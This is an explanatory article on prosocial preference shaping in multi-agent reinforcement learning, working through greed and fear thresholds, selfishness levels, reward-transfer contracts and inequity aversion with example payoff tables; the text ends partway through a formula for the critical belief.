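# Prosocial preference shaping: turning social dilemmas into coordination problems

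## What prosocial shaping is and which failures it is meant to cure

Prosocial preference shaping is a technique for training several AI agents together. The designer keeps the environment the same but changes what each agent learns to pursue, by making its reward depend partly on how well the others do. Such agents have social preferences as defined in CORE Econ's textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, because their utility depends on what happens to others as well as on their own payoffs. Designers usually give agents these preferences because self-interested agents that learn together often end up exploiting each other, which leaves them all worse off.

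Suppose two learning agents meet repeatedly, and each time, each agent either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each earns 5 points. If both defect, each earns 3. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 6 and the cooperator loses 2. An agent that pursues only its own points does better by defecting whatever its partner does (6 beats 5, and 3 beats −2), so two such agents earn 3 each when they could have earned 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* describes the version that gave the game its name, in which two suspects each do better by testifying against the other, so both serve two years when they would have served one if both had stayed silent.

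The points that the environment pays are each agent's raw reward, and the designer does not touch them. What changes is the number that the learning algorithm maximises, the shaped reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used a simple rule for two agents:

shaped reward = (1 − w) × own raw reward + w × partner's raw reward

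The prosocial weight, w, is 0 for a selfish agent, 1/2 for one that counts both rewards equally and 1 for one that ignores its own. (A designer can also penalise unequal rewards, or favour a particular ratio between an agent's reward and everyone else's.)

Suppose w is 1/4 for both agents. An agent that defects against a cooperator now gets ¾ × 6 + ¼ × (−2) = 4, and the cooperator gets ¾ × (−2) + ¼ × 6 = 0. Mutual cooperation still gives each agent 5 and mutual defection still gives each 3, because both agents earn the same in those cases. An agent therefore does better to cooperate with a cooperator (5 rather than 4) and to defect against a defector (3 rather than 0). This makes mutual cooperation stable, but mutual defection is also still stable, and it leaves both agents worse off.

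That is still progress, because under the shaped rewards an agent cooperates when it is certain that its partner will, whereas under the raw rewards it would defect anyway. The remaining problem is getting each agent to expect the other to cooperate.

### The games

In game theory, an action is dominant when it is an agent's best choice whatever the other agent does. A pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium when neither agent can gain by changing its own action alone. If u₁ is agent 1's payoff, the pair (a₁\*, a₂\*) is an equilibrium when u₁(a₁\*, a₂\*) ≥ u₁(a₁, a₂\*) for every alternative a₁, and the same holds for agent 2. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, since the only one in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

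Four payoffs describe any symmetric game of this kind: T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) count a game as a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and when agents have a reason to defect. That reason can be greed (T > R), the gain from exploiting a cooperator, fear (P > S), the loss an agent avoids by not being exploited, or both. The condition 2R > T + S rules out games in which two agents would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

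Greed and fear sort the games, given that R > P:

| Game | Greed, T − R | Fear, P − S | Equilibria in single actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | positive | positive | both defect |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | negative | positive | both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | positive | negative | one defects while the other cooperates, either way round |
| Cooperation dominant | negative | negative | both cooperate |

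Leibo and colleagues illustrate chicken with T = 4, R = 3, P = 0 and S = 1, and the stag hunt with T = 3, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. The last row of the table is not a social dilemma, because neither reason to defect remains.

Authors define the stag hunt slightly differently. Peysakhovich and Lerer also require T ≥ P, meaning that a defector does at least as well when its partner cooperates as when its partner defects. The shaped game above meets this condition, with R, T, P, S of 5, 4, 3, 0. Raising the weight to 1/2 lowers T to 2, below P at 3. Both equilibria remain, so the game is still an assurance game in the broad sense, but a theorem about their "generalized Stag Hunts" no longer applies to it.

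The running examples are three prisoner's dilemmas. The two agents above were playing Game A, and Game C appears in Leibo and colleagues' paper. Each cell gives agent 1's raw reward, then agent 2's.

| Agent 1's action | Game A: agent 2 cooperates | Game A: agent 2 defects | Game B: agent 2 cooperates | Game B: agent 2 defects | Game C: agent 2 cooperates | Game C: agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
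| Cooperate | 5, 5 | −2, 6 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 6, −2 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

All three games have the same single equilibrium, and a selfish agent would treat them alike, but they differ in the relative sizes of greed and fear. In Game A greed is 1 and fear is 5, so an agent gains little by cheating and loses a lot by being cheated. In Game B greed is 2 and fear is 1. In Game C both are 1. These relative sizes determine which game a given prosocial weight produces, and the result is not always an assurance game.

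### Three causes of a bad outcome

A group can score below its potential for different reasons, and a designer who knows only the score cannot tell which one applies.

An agent may gain by exploiting the others. Suppose two agents in Game C cooperate and receive 3 each, until one discovers that it can receive 4 by defecting, and switches. This is defection in the strict sense, and prosocial shaping acts on it directly by counting the victim's loss against the exploiter's gain.

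Coordination can fail even when no agent exploits another. In the shaped version of Game A, two agents can both defect and receive 3. Both would prefer the outcome worth 5, but an agent that switches alone gets 0.

Another failure is the division problem, in which several outcomes are efficient but the agents disagree about which to choose. Suppose a shared pump needs one minder, who earns 1 while the other agent earns 3, and neither earns anything if the pump stops. Each agent wants the other to mind the pump. If each gives a weight of 1/2 to its own payoff and 1/2 to the other's, both arrangements are worth 2 to both agents. They no longer disagree, but they still have to settle who minds the pump.

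Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, use a number to distinguish defection from coordination failure. They add a multiple of the group's total reward to each agent's payoff and find the smallest multiple that makes some outcome that is best for the group a Nash equilibrium. For a stag hunt this minimum is zero, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the agents' only problem is which equilibrium they reach. For chicken and the prisoner's dilemma it is above zero. Adding exactly that minimum to a prisoner's dilemma sometimes removes the dilemma altogether and sometimes turns it into a stag hunt.

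The causes can be hard to tell apart in practice because they can produce identical records. In Game A, two selfish agents defect and earn 3 raw points each, and so do two agents with a weight of 1/4 that have fallen into the bad equilibrium. The selfish agents defect because they have no motive to cooperate, whereas the prosocial agents have a motive but no reason to expect their partners to cooperate.

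### Learning agents in simulated worlds

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its policy (its rule for choosing actions from what it observes) to increase its long-run total reward. In independent multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent treats the others as part of the environment. It does not reason about what they are learning, so when they change their behaviour, the environment seems to change. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that if independent learners settle on fixed, deterministic strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. When there are several equilibria, the starting conditions help determine which one the agents reach. Shaping changes the reward that the agents maximise, so the relevant equilibria are those of the shaped game.

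In a payoff table, cooperation is a single move, but in most settings an agent has to learn to cooperate over many steps, with a partial view of what is going on. Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to capture this. To test a simulated world, they take a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, and play members of the sets against each other many times. The average long-run rewards fill the four cells of a payoff table. If the table satisfies the inequalities above, the world is a sequential social dilemma.

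They tried the test on two games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can "tag" each other with a beam, which removes the victim for a while. Defecting means tagging often. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and a capture pays more when both are close by. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, while Wolfpack yielded prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken, depending on the settings. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, apparently because the harder skill is aiming the beam at a rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. Agents may therefore fail to cooperate simply because they have not learned how, which a designer could not see from a payoff table.

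The 2017 results came from small networks and are specific to that period, but the definition is still in use. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) restates it, and Roesch and colleagues build on it.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extends the idea to larger groups, where a full payoff table becomes unwieldy. It compares one agent's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting for each possible number of other cooperators. Fear then means that defecting gives the higher payoff when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does so when many cooperate. The paper's two five-agent worlds have become common test environments.

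In Harvest, the agents share a commons, a resource that each is tempted to overuse. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it picks, and apples grow back faster when more unpicked ones are nearby. If the agents pick every apple in a patch, nothing grows there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

Cleanup is a public-goods game, in which somebody has to make a sacrifice for something everyone enjoys. Each apple is again worth 1 point, but apples grow only if agents leave the orchard to clear waste from an aquifer elsewhere on the map, and clearing waste earns nothing. Each episode starts with so much waste that no apples can grow.

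To check that Harvest and Cleanup are both social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues trained agents in altered versions. In Harvest, they forced some agents to show restraint by preventing them from picking in sparse patches. In Cleanup, they forced some agents to free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the others a small group reward. The resulting rewards satisfied the inequalities that define a social dilemma. In both environments, defecting also brings an immediate reward while the damage comes later, so an agent may overharvest because it has never connected its picking with the bare ground that follows. Hughes and colleagues treat this difficulty with delayed effects as an obstacle separate from collective action.

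Cleanup is a hard test for prosocial shaping because all three causes of failure can occur in it. An agent gains by staying among the apples while others clean. If nobody cleans, everyone gets nothing. And since only some agents need to clean, even a group that wants to cooperate has to decide who does it.

Peysakhovich and Lerer use "Harvest" for a different game, in which two agents move on a 5 × 5 grid where plants appear young and later mature. Picking a young plant gives the picker 1 point, while picking a mature one gives both agents 2 points. Waiting for the plants to mature is already an equilibrium, so the game resembles a stag hunt. Success in it is evidence about coordination, but little evidence about whether shaping can restrain agents in the commons.

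### Where the idea comes from

Prosocial shaping relies on a distinction older than multi-agent learning. Amartya Sen drew it in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper about how much a society should save. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, summarises the two games Sen compared. The "isolation paradox" is a many-player prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is dominant. In the "assurance problem", cooperating is the best reply, but only if everyone else cooperates. Hammond adds that a utilitarian should want to turn any isolation paradox into an assurance problem, and one way he considers is to modify the players' preferences.

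Sen took that route himself in a 1974 essay, which Macintosh (1991) sets out and criticises in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the rankings below, CD means "I cooperate, you defect", and so on. A player in a prisoner's dilemma ranks the outcomes DC, CC, DD, CD, from best to worst. Sen proposed two rankings that a moral person might have instead. Assurance preferences run CC, DC, DD, CD, the same order as the shaped payoffs in Game A at a weight of 1/4. Other-regarding preferences run CC, CD, DC, DD, and they make cooperation dominant. Sen claimed that people who merely act as if they had one of these rankings end up better off by their original, selfish one, because they get their second-best outcome (CC) instead of their third-best (DD). Similarly, a designer who shapes rewards trains agents on the shaped reward in the hope that their raw reward rises.

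Macintosh objected that a player who adopts other-regarding preferences alone invites exploitation, so no selfish player has reason to go first. Most of this objection disappears when one designer writes the rewards of both agents, but it applies again when the partner belongs to somebody else. His objection to assurance preferences is harder to answer. If the players choose in secret, each will cooperate if it expects the other to, but knowing that the other is in the same position gives neither a reason to expect cooperation. (If their moves are public, one player can start and the other will follow.) Sen thought that common knowledge of preferences and rationality would provide the assurance. On the payoffs alone, Macintosh's argument is stronger, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the assurance game however well the players know each other's preferences.

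The terms for this change come from social psychology. The chapter *Interdependence theory* traces the theory to Thibaut and Kelley in 1959, with a fuller statement by Kelley and Thibaut in 1978. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) applied the theory to learning agents. In the theory, people in an experiment receive a "given matrix" of payoffs from the rules, apply an "outcome transformation" that reflects how they feel about different distributions of payoffs, and then act on the resulting "effective matrix". The theory was meant to explain why people depart from what game theory predicts for the given matrix. For artificial agents, the designer chooses the transformation and has to work out which game the effective matrix defines.

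## Working out which game a prosocial weight produces

A designer who knows the four raw payoffs can calculate which game the shaped agents face at any weight. Suppose both agents have the same prosocial weight, w. The weight leaves R and P unchanged and affects only the outcomes in which the agents earn different rewards. An agent that defects on a cooperator now gets

T′ = (1 − w)T + wS = T − w(T − S)

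and an agent that cooperates with a defector gets

S′ = (1 − w)S + wT = S + w(T − S)

As w rises, the exploiter's payoff falls by exactly as much as the victim's payoff rises.

Take an agent whose partner cooperates. It gets R for cooperating and T′ for defecting, so cooperation is a best reply when R ≥ T − w(T − S), which rearranges to

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − S)

If the partner defects, the agent gets S′ for cooperating and P for defecting. Cooperation is then a best reply when

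w ≥ (P − S) / (T − S)

The numerators are greed and fear, so these two values can go by the names greed threshold and fear threshold. They share a denominator, the distance between the exploiter's payoff and the victim's. (At exactly a threshold the agent is indifferent.)

Each increase in w reduces greed and fear by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Whichever is larger in the raw game disappears last, and that determines what happens between the two thresholds.

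### Assurance, chicken or neither

In Game A (T, R, P, S of 6, 5, 3, −2), T − S is 8, greed is 1 and fear is 5, so the greed threshold is 1/8, or 0.125, and the fear threshold is 5/8, or 0.625. In Game B (5, 3, 1, 0), the greed threshold is 0.4 and the fear threshold is 0.2. In Game C (4, 3, 1, 0), both are 0.25.

The table gives the shaped payoffs at one weight in each range. Comparing the first two payoffs in a row shows an agent's best reply to a cooperator, and comparing the last two shows its best reply to a defector.

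| Game | w | Cooperate with a cooperator (R) | Defect on a cooperator (T′) | Cooperate with a defector (S′) | Defect on a defector (P) | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 5 | 5.2 | −1.2 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A | 0.25 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | Assurance game |
| A | 0.75 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | Cooperation dominant |
| B | 0.1 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Chicken |
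| B | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Cooperation dominant |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| C | 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Indifference everywhere |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Cooperation dominant |

Game A becomes an assurance game because greed disappears first. At prosocial weights between 0.125 and 0.625, an agent no longer wants to exploit a cooperator but still wants to protect itself from a defector.

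In Game B, fear disappears first. Between 0.2 and 0.4 an agent would rather cooperate with a defector than join it in defecting, because the partner's 5 points now count for something. But it would still exploit a cooperator. The result is chicken, with two equilibria in which one agent defects and the other gives way. At a weight of 0.3 the pair earns 5 raw points between them in either equilibrium, up from 2 under mutual defection, but one agent takes all 5. The other earns nothing, when two selfish agents would have earned 1 each. So a moderate dose of concern for others can raise the total and still leave one agent worse off than no concern at all. (Which agent gives way is a division problem.)

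Game C has no middle range because greed and fear both reach zero at a weight of 0.25, above which cooperation is dominant. A payoff table estimated from experience will almost never have exactly equal greed and fear. If Game C's sucker's payoff were −0.1 instead of 0, it would have a narrow assurance range, from about 0.244 to 0.268. If the payoff were +0.1, it would have a narrow range of chicken instead.

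The game that a given weight produces therefore depends on the payoffs. At w = 0.22, Game A is an assurance game, Game B is chicken and Game C is still a prisoner's dilemma.

*Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (2016) holds R and P fixed and plots every symmetric two-action game as a point, with T on one axis and S on the other. The lines T = R and S = P divide the plane into four quadrants: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, chicken, and the game in which cooperation is dominant, which the paper calls the harmony game. Shaping moves a game along a diagonal, because T falls as fast as S rises. The diagonal starts in the prisoner's dilemma quadrant and ends in the harmony quadrant. It crosses the stag hunt or chicken on the way, unless it passes through the point where all four quadrants meet.

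At the meeting point, T + S = R + P, so a designer only has to compare the two sums. The middle range is an assurance game if T + S is smaller, as in Game A (4 against 8), and chicken if it is larger, as in Game B (5 against 4).

### Identical goals do not guarantee cooperation

At w = 1/2 each agent's shaped reward is half of the group's total. The agents then have identical goals, and it is tempting to assume that nothing can go wrong. Game A shows otherwise. Its shaped payoffs at this weight are:

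| Game A, w = 1/2 | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 2 |
| Defect | 2 | 3 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Two defectors earn 6 raw points together. If one starts to cooperate, its payoff drops to −2 while its partner's rises to 6, and the total falls to 4. An agent that cares only about the total therefore has a good reason not to cooperate alone. Both agents know that mutual cooperation would earn them 10 points in total, and both want that outcome, but neither can reach it unless the other also cooperates.

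Lone cooperation lowers the total payoff when T + S < 2P. The fear threshold is then above 1/2, so agents would have to weight their partner's payoff more than their own to remove mutual defection as an equilibrium. At w = 3/4 in Game A, a lone cooperator loses 5 points and its partner gains 3. The agent still prefers this because ¾ × 3 is more than ¼ × 5, even though the pair's total falls by 2 points, at least until the partner also cooperates.

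The greed threshold has no such problem. It is below 1/2 whenever 2R > T + S, and that inequality is part of the usual definition of a social dilemma. So equal concern always makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Whether it also removes the bad equilibrium depends on where T + S falls:

| Sum of the unequal payoffs | As w rises from 0 to 1/2 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T + S below 2P | Prisoner's dilemma, then an assurance game that lasts beyond 1/2 | Game A |
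| Between 2P and R + P | Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game, cooperation dominant | Game C with S lowered to −1 |
| Equal to R + P | Prisoner's dilemma, then cooperation dominant | Game C |
| Between R + P and 2R | Prisoner's dilemma, chicken, cooperation dominant | Game B |

### Two meanings of "resolved"

Researchers who ask how much concern for others it takes to resolve a dilemma have meant different things by the word.

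Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask only that the best outcome become stable. The selfishness level, α, is the smallest multiple of the group's total reward that achieves this when added to each agent's payoff. They calculate it from what they call the appeal factor of a deviation, which is the deviator's gain divided by the group's loss. For a two-agent dilemma with T > R that ratio is

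α = (T − R) / (2R − T − S)

In Game A, a defector gains 1 and the group loses 6, so the selfishness level is 1/6. In Game C it is 1/2. In Game B it is 2, because an agent that defects on a cooperator gains 2 while the group loses only 1, which makes defecting hard to discourage.

These numbers look different from the greed thresholds but carry the same information. Adding α times the total gives an agent's own reward a coefficient of 1 + α and its partner's a coefficient of α. Dividing both by their sum turns them into shares, which gives

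w = α / (1 + 2α)

Apt and Schäfer prove this equivalence, along with similar ones for other models of altruism. It converts α values of 1/6, 2 and 1/2 into w values of 0.125, 0.4 and 0.25. Because w stays below 1/2 however large α becomes, no selfishness level corresponds to an agent that weights its partner's payoff above its own. Therefore, no value of α removes mutual defection from Game A.

Apt and Schäfer also considered a stricter measure, the smallest α at which every equilibrium is optimal, but found it unpromising because it is often infinite. In one of their examples, two agents get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium at every α, since neither agent can raise either payoff by switching alone. An infinite value is still useful to a designer because it means no amount of concern for the total will rule out every bad equilibrium.

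Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) adopt a stricter standard. They count a dilemma as resolved when each agent's part in an optimal outcome is dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do. Their agents contract to give part of their future rewards to the others, divided equally. The symmetrical self-interest level is the largest share that every agent can keep while the contract still resolves the dilemma. For two agents, the arithmetic is the same as for a prosocial weight, where the share kept is 1 − w. But the contract transfers actual rewards between agents, whereas a prosocial weight leaves the raw rewards unchanged.

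*Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses Game C as its example of a prisoner's dilemma. The game's self-interest level is 3/4, and the paper gives the payoffs when each agent keeps exactly that share of its reward. An agent then gets 3 if its partner cooperates and 1 if its partner defects, whatever it does itself. If the agents keep less than 3/4, cooperation becomes strictly better.

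The table below compares the two standards. The last column for Game A applies the formula outside the range of games Willis and colleagues designed it for.

| Game | Selfishness level, α | w that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium | w that makes cooperation dominant | Largest share of own reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 3/8 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3/5 |
| C | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3/4 |

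Stabilising mutual cooperation requires removing greed, and making cooperation dominant requires removing fear as well. In Games B and C, no fear remains once greed is removed, so the same weight meets both standards. The required weights differ only in Game A, where making cooperation dominant takes five times the weight needed to stabilise mutual cooperation.

Roesch and colleagues prove a theorem that covers this split. When α is exactly the selfishness level of a prisoner's dilemma, neither reason to defect remains if P ≤ T − R, and they call the dilemma resolved. If P > T − R, a stag hunt remains. Their formulas apply to payoffs with S = 0, where P equals fear, so the theorem compares fear with greed. Other payoffs first need a constant added to all four to bring S to zero, which does not change the selfishness level. For Game A, this gives 8, 7, 5 and 0, so fear is 5, greed is 1, and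 a stag hunt remains. Without this step, their formula for the selfishness level, (T − R) / (2R − T), gives 1/4 for Game A instead of the correct 1/6.

Under the theorem, Game C counts as resolved at its selfishness level because neither greed nor fear is positive. But its agents are then indifferent between their actions, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium. A designer who wants them to cooperate should set the prosocial weight slightly above this threshold.

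### Whether Game A is a social dilemma at all

Game A is not a social dilemma under Willis and colleagues' definition, which requires the group's total payoff to rise whenever an agent switches from defecting to cooperating, regardless of what the others are doing. In Game A, the total falls from 6 to 4 when one of two defectors switches.

Most definitions of a prisoner's dilemma are looser. Game A meets the inequalities of Leibo and colleagues. It also meets the current definition in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026), which requires T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. Neither definition compares T + S with 2P.

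Under the stricter definition, cooperation always raises the total reward, so agents that share all rewards equally will always want to cooperate. This guarantees that n agents can resolve the dilemma while each keeps 1/n of its own reward, and in some games they can keep more. Two agents can therefore always keep half in games that meet this definition. Game A does not meet it, and its agents can keep at most 3/8, so w = 1/2 is not sufficient for every game with the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma.

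Willis and colleagues argue that games in which cooperation can lower the total are better seen as a social dilemma combined with a coordination game. Game A fits this description well. A small weight resolves the dilemma but leaves a coordination problem that greater concern for the total cannot remove.

They also defend dominance as the right standard. There may be several optimal equilibria, with no way for the agents to know which to choose. Even with a single equilibrium, an agent may not play its part if it suspects that the others will not play theirs. They illustrate this with a three-agent game called Too Many Cooks in Prison, in which the total reward is highest when exactly two agents cooperate. When each agent keeps 3/5 of its reward, all three ways of choosing the two cooperators are equilibria, so the game is resolved by the looser standard. But because the agents are in identical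 positions, equal sharing cannot make one arrangement dominant. For that, they have to agree in advance who will defect and then share unequally, with each keeping only 3/11.

Both grounds are sound, but dominance is not the better target in every game. In Game A, it requires agents willing to reduce the total payoff to benefit their partner, and a selfish partner from outside the group can easily exploit such agents. A weight between 0.125 and 0.5 is much less demanding, but the agents must then come to expect cooperation from each other, which depends on their beliefs and on how they learn.

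### When the designer weights something other than points

The thresholds assume that shaped reward is a weighted average of raw rewards. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use logarithms instead, because maximising a plain total can leave some agents with very little. Each agent maximises the log of its own payoff plus α times the log of its partner's. When T > R, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at

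α = (log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

The threshold is still the temptation divided by the victim's loss. But logarithms need positive payoffs, so the designer has to add a constant to every payoff in Game C, and the threshold depends on that constant. Adding 1 gives payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1 and a threshold of about 0.16. Adding 10 gives about 0.28. With unlogged points the threshold is 1/3 (a weight of 1/4 on the partner against 3/4 on oneself), whatever constant the designer adds. The log threshold is lower because a fall to a very low payoff counts for more on a log scale, which gives an agent more reason to avoid inflicting one.

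The formula covers only the looser meaning of "resolved", so fear needs a separate calculation. In Game C with 1 added, an agent facing a defector prefers to cooperate only once α reaches about 0.76. Between 0.16 and 0.76, the agents are in an assurance game. A plain weight would have taken Game C straight to dominant cooperation, so a fairer objective can create a coordination problem that the simpler one avoids.

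### More than two agents

With more than two agents, let w be the weight each agent puts on the average reward of the others. A standard case is the linear public-goods game, which Apt and Schäfer analyse. Each of n agents decides how much of its budget to put into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by m, a number between 1 and n, and split equally among the agents.

A contributed point costs the contributor 1 and returns m/n to every agent, the contributor included. Its effect on the contributor's shaped reward is

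(1 − w)(m/n − 1) + w(m/n) = m/n − 1 + w

so contributing pays once w ≥ 1 − m/n. The amounts that others contribute do not appear in this expression. Greed and fear are therefore equal, and the game behaves like Game C, passing straight to dominant cooperation.

The threshold rises with the size of the group, but how alarming that looks depends on the unit. In the notation of Apt and Schäfer, the selfishness level is (1 − m/n) / (m − 1). A third unit is the weight on each other agent as a fraction of the weight on oneself. With a multiplier of 3, the thresholds are:

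| Agents | Weight on the others' average, w | Selfishness level, α | Weight on each other agent, relative to oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.485 | 0.33 |

An agent with a prosocial weight of 0.97 in a group of 100 still cares about itself three times as much as it does about any other individual. Its total concern for others exceeds its concern for itself only because there are 99 of them.

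Whether a weight multiplies a sum or an average can determine whether a dilemma appears to ease in larger groups. Apt and Schäfer also study an n-agent prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs c and gives b to every other agent. The selfishness level is c / (b(n − 1) − c), which shrinks as the group grows, and they conclude that the dilemma becomes less acute. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the level falls from 1/2 for two agents to 1/26 for ten, because α applies to a total that keeps growing. But the required weight on the others' average is c / (b + c), which in this example is 1/4 for any number of agents. A designer who copies a coefficient from one paper into another system needs to check whether it multiplies a sum or an average.

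Some games have no finite selfishness level. In the commons game of Apt and Schäfer, each agent claims a fraction of a resource, and each unit claimed is worth less as total use rises. The total reward is highest when the agents claim half the resource between them. Near that point, claiming slightly more benefits the agent but barely reduces the total reward, so the appeal factor has no upper limit. Only agents that weigh everyone equally will claim exactly half in total.

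The selfishness level is infinite, but coming close to the best outcome may be enough. With two agents, in the equilibrium where both earn something, each claims (1 − w) / (3 − 2w) of the resource. Selfish agents claim a third each and earn 0.222 in total, while the best possible total is 0.25. At w = 1/4, agents claim 0.3 each and earn 0.24 in total, so a modest weight recovers well over half of the loss from selfishness. Where agents can vary how much they take, the weight needed for the best outcome is a poor guide to how much a small weight would achieve.

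### Caring about the right agents

A single weight on everyone else does not reflect who affects whom. Willis and colleagues show the drawback with two three-agent versions of Game C. In both, a defector gains 1 and a cooperator provides benefits worth 3. In the symmetrical version, each of the other two agents receives 1.5. In the cyclical version, the agents form a ring and each cooperator gives all 3 to the next agent.

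If the agents share equally with everyone, both games have a self-interest level of 3/5. An agent that keeps a share s of its own reward loses s by cooperating. Cooperating also raises the other agents' rewards by 3 in total, and the agent receives (1 − s)/2 of that increase. It breaks even when s = 3(1 − s)/2, so s = 3/5.

The cyclical game allows a better contract, in which each agent keeps 3/4 and gives 1/4 only to the agent whose cooperation benefits it. A cooperator then loses 3/4 of a point and receives a quarter of the 3 points it created, which is also 3/4. The general self-interest level, as Willis and colleagues call it, is the best level that such targeted sharing can reach. It is 3/4 for the cyclical game, the same as for two agents. For the symmetrical game it remains 3/5, because each agent affects both of the others.

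In a ring of any size, agents can keep 3/4 of their rewards, while in the symmetrical game ten agents can each keep only 1/4 and a hundred can each keep about 3%. If agents on a circle all affect each other, but the effect halves with each step of distance, the share they can keep levels off at 3/7 as the number of agents grows. If one central agent deals with all the others, and they deal only with it, the share falls as steeply as in the symmetrical game, because the central agent has to divide its reward among all the others to make cooperating worthwhile for them.

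Keeping 3% instead of 75% matters a great deal for agents that have to hand over real rewards, but less when a designer is only setting preferences. In all the contracts above for the ring and the symmetrical game, an agent values each agent it counts at exactly one third of itself, as at the threshold of the two-agent Game C. The targeted contract removes only the weight on agents whose rewards the cooperator cannot affect. In training, that weight would probably add noise to the shaped reward, since the agent would be rewarded or penalised for events it had no part in.

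Willis and colleagues compute the best targeted contract for an arbitrary payoff table with a linear program, which finds the best values under a set of linear constraints. The program needs a constraint for each agent under each combination of the others' actions, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. On a laptop it took 0.02 seconds for eight agents and 86 seconds for seventeen. Simulated worlds do not come with a payoff table, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimate their self-interest level by other means in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*.

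## Choosing between a prosocial weight, inequity aversion and social value orientation

A prosocial weight counts a partner's points at the same rate whether the partner is ahead of the agent or behind it. People rarely weigh others' outcomes this evenly, and designers have also borrowed inequity aversion and social value orientation from research on how people treat each other. Both can make mutual cooperation stable. They differ from a prosocial weight mainly in how they change the reward of an agent that cooperates while its partner defects, which determines whether mutual defection remains an equilibrium in the shaped game.

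### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people share fairly in some economic experiments and act selfishly in others. They assumed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, whichever side of the inequality they are on. For two agents the formula is

shaped reward = own raw reward − a × (amount by which the agent is behind) − b × (amount by which it is ahead)

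Only one penalty can apply at a time. In a larger group, the agent compares itself with each of the others, adds up the gaps on each side and divides by the number of others. It ignores inequality among the others.

An agent with b = 1/2 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer partner. At b = 1 it would throw a dollar away to reduce its lead. Fehr and Schmidt found this so implausible that they required b to be below 1. They set no upper limit on a. An agent with a = 4 would give up a dollar to reduce a richer partner's payoff by $1.25. They also assumed that a is at least as large as b, because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead, but a designer does not have to make the same assumption.

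Inequity aversion amounts to a prosocial weight that changes sign. While the agent is ahead, its shaped reward is (1 − b) × own reward + b × partner's reward, which is a prosocial weight of b. When it falls behind, its shaped reward becomes (1 + a) × own reward − a × partner's reward, so every point the partner earns lowers the agent's shaped reward.

In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, inequity aversion changes only the two unequal payoffs:

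T′ = T − b(T − S)

S′ = S − a(T − S)

The exploiter's payoff falls as it did under a prosocial weight, so cooperation becomes a best reply to cooperation once b reaches the greed threshold (0.125 in Game A, 0.4 in Game B and 0.25 in Game C). But the victim's payoff never rises, and S was already below P, so defection remains the best reply to defection at any a and b. Above the greed threshold, all three games are therefore assurance games, and cooperation never becomes dominant.

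This matters most in Game B, where raising the prosocial weight first turns the game into chicken and then makes cooperation dominant. Under inequity aversion, the game stays a prisoner's dilemma until b reaches 0.4, then becomes an assurance game. Inequity aversion therefore avoids the equilibria in which one agent takes all 5 points, but mutual defection, which earns each agent 1, remains an equilibrium however high b is.

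How much trouble the bad equilibrium causes depends on the critical belief, p\*, which is how likely an agent must think its partner's cooperation is before cooperating pays:

p\* = (P − S′) / ((P − S′) + (R − T′))

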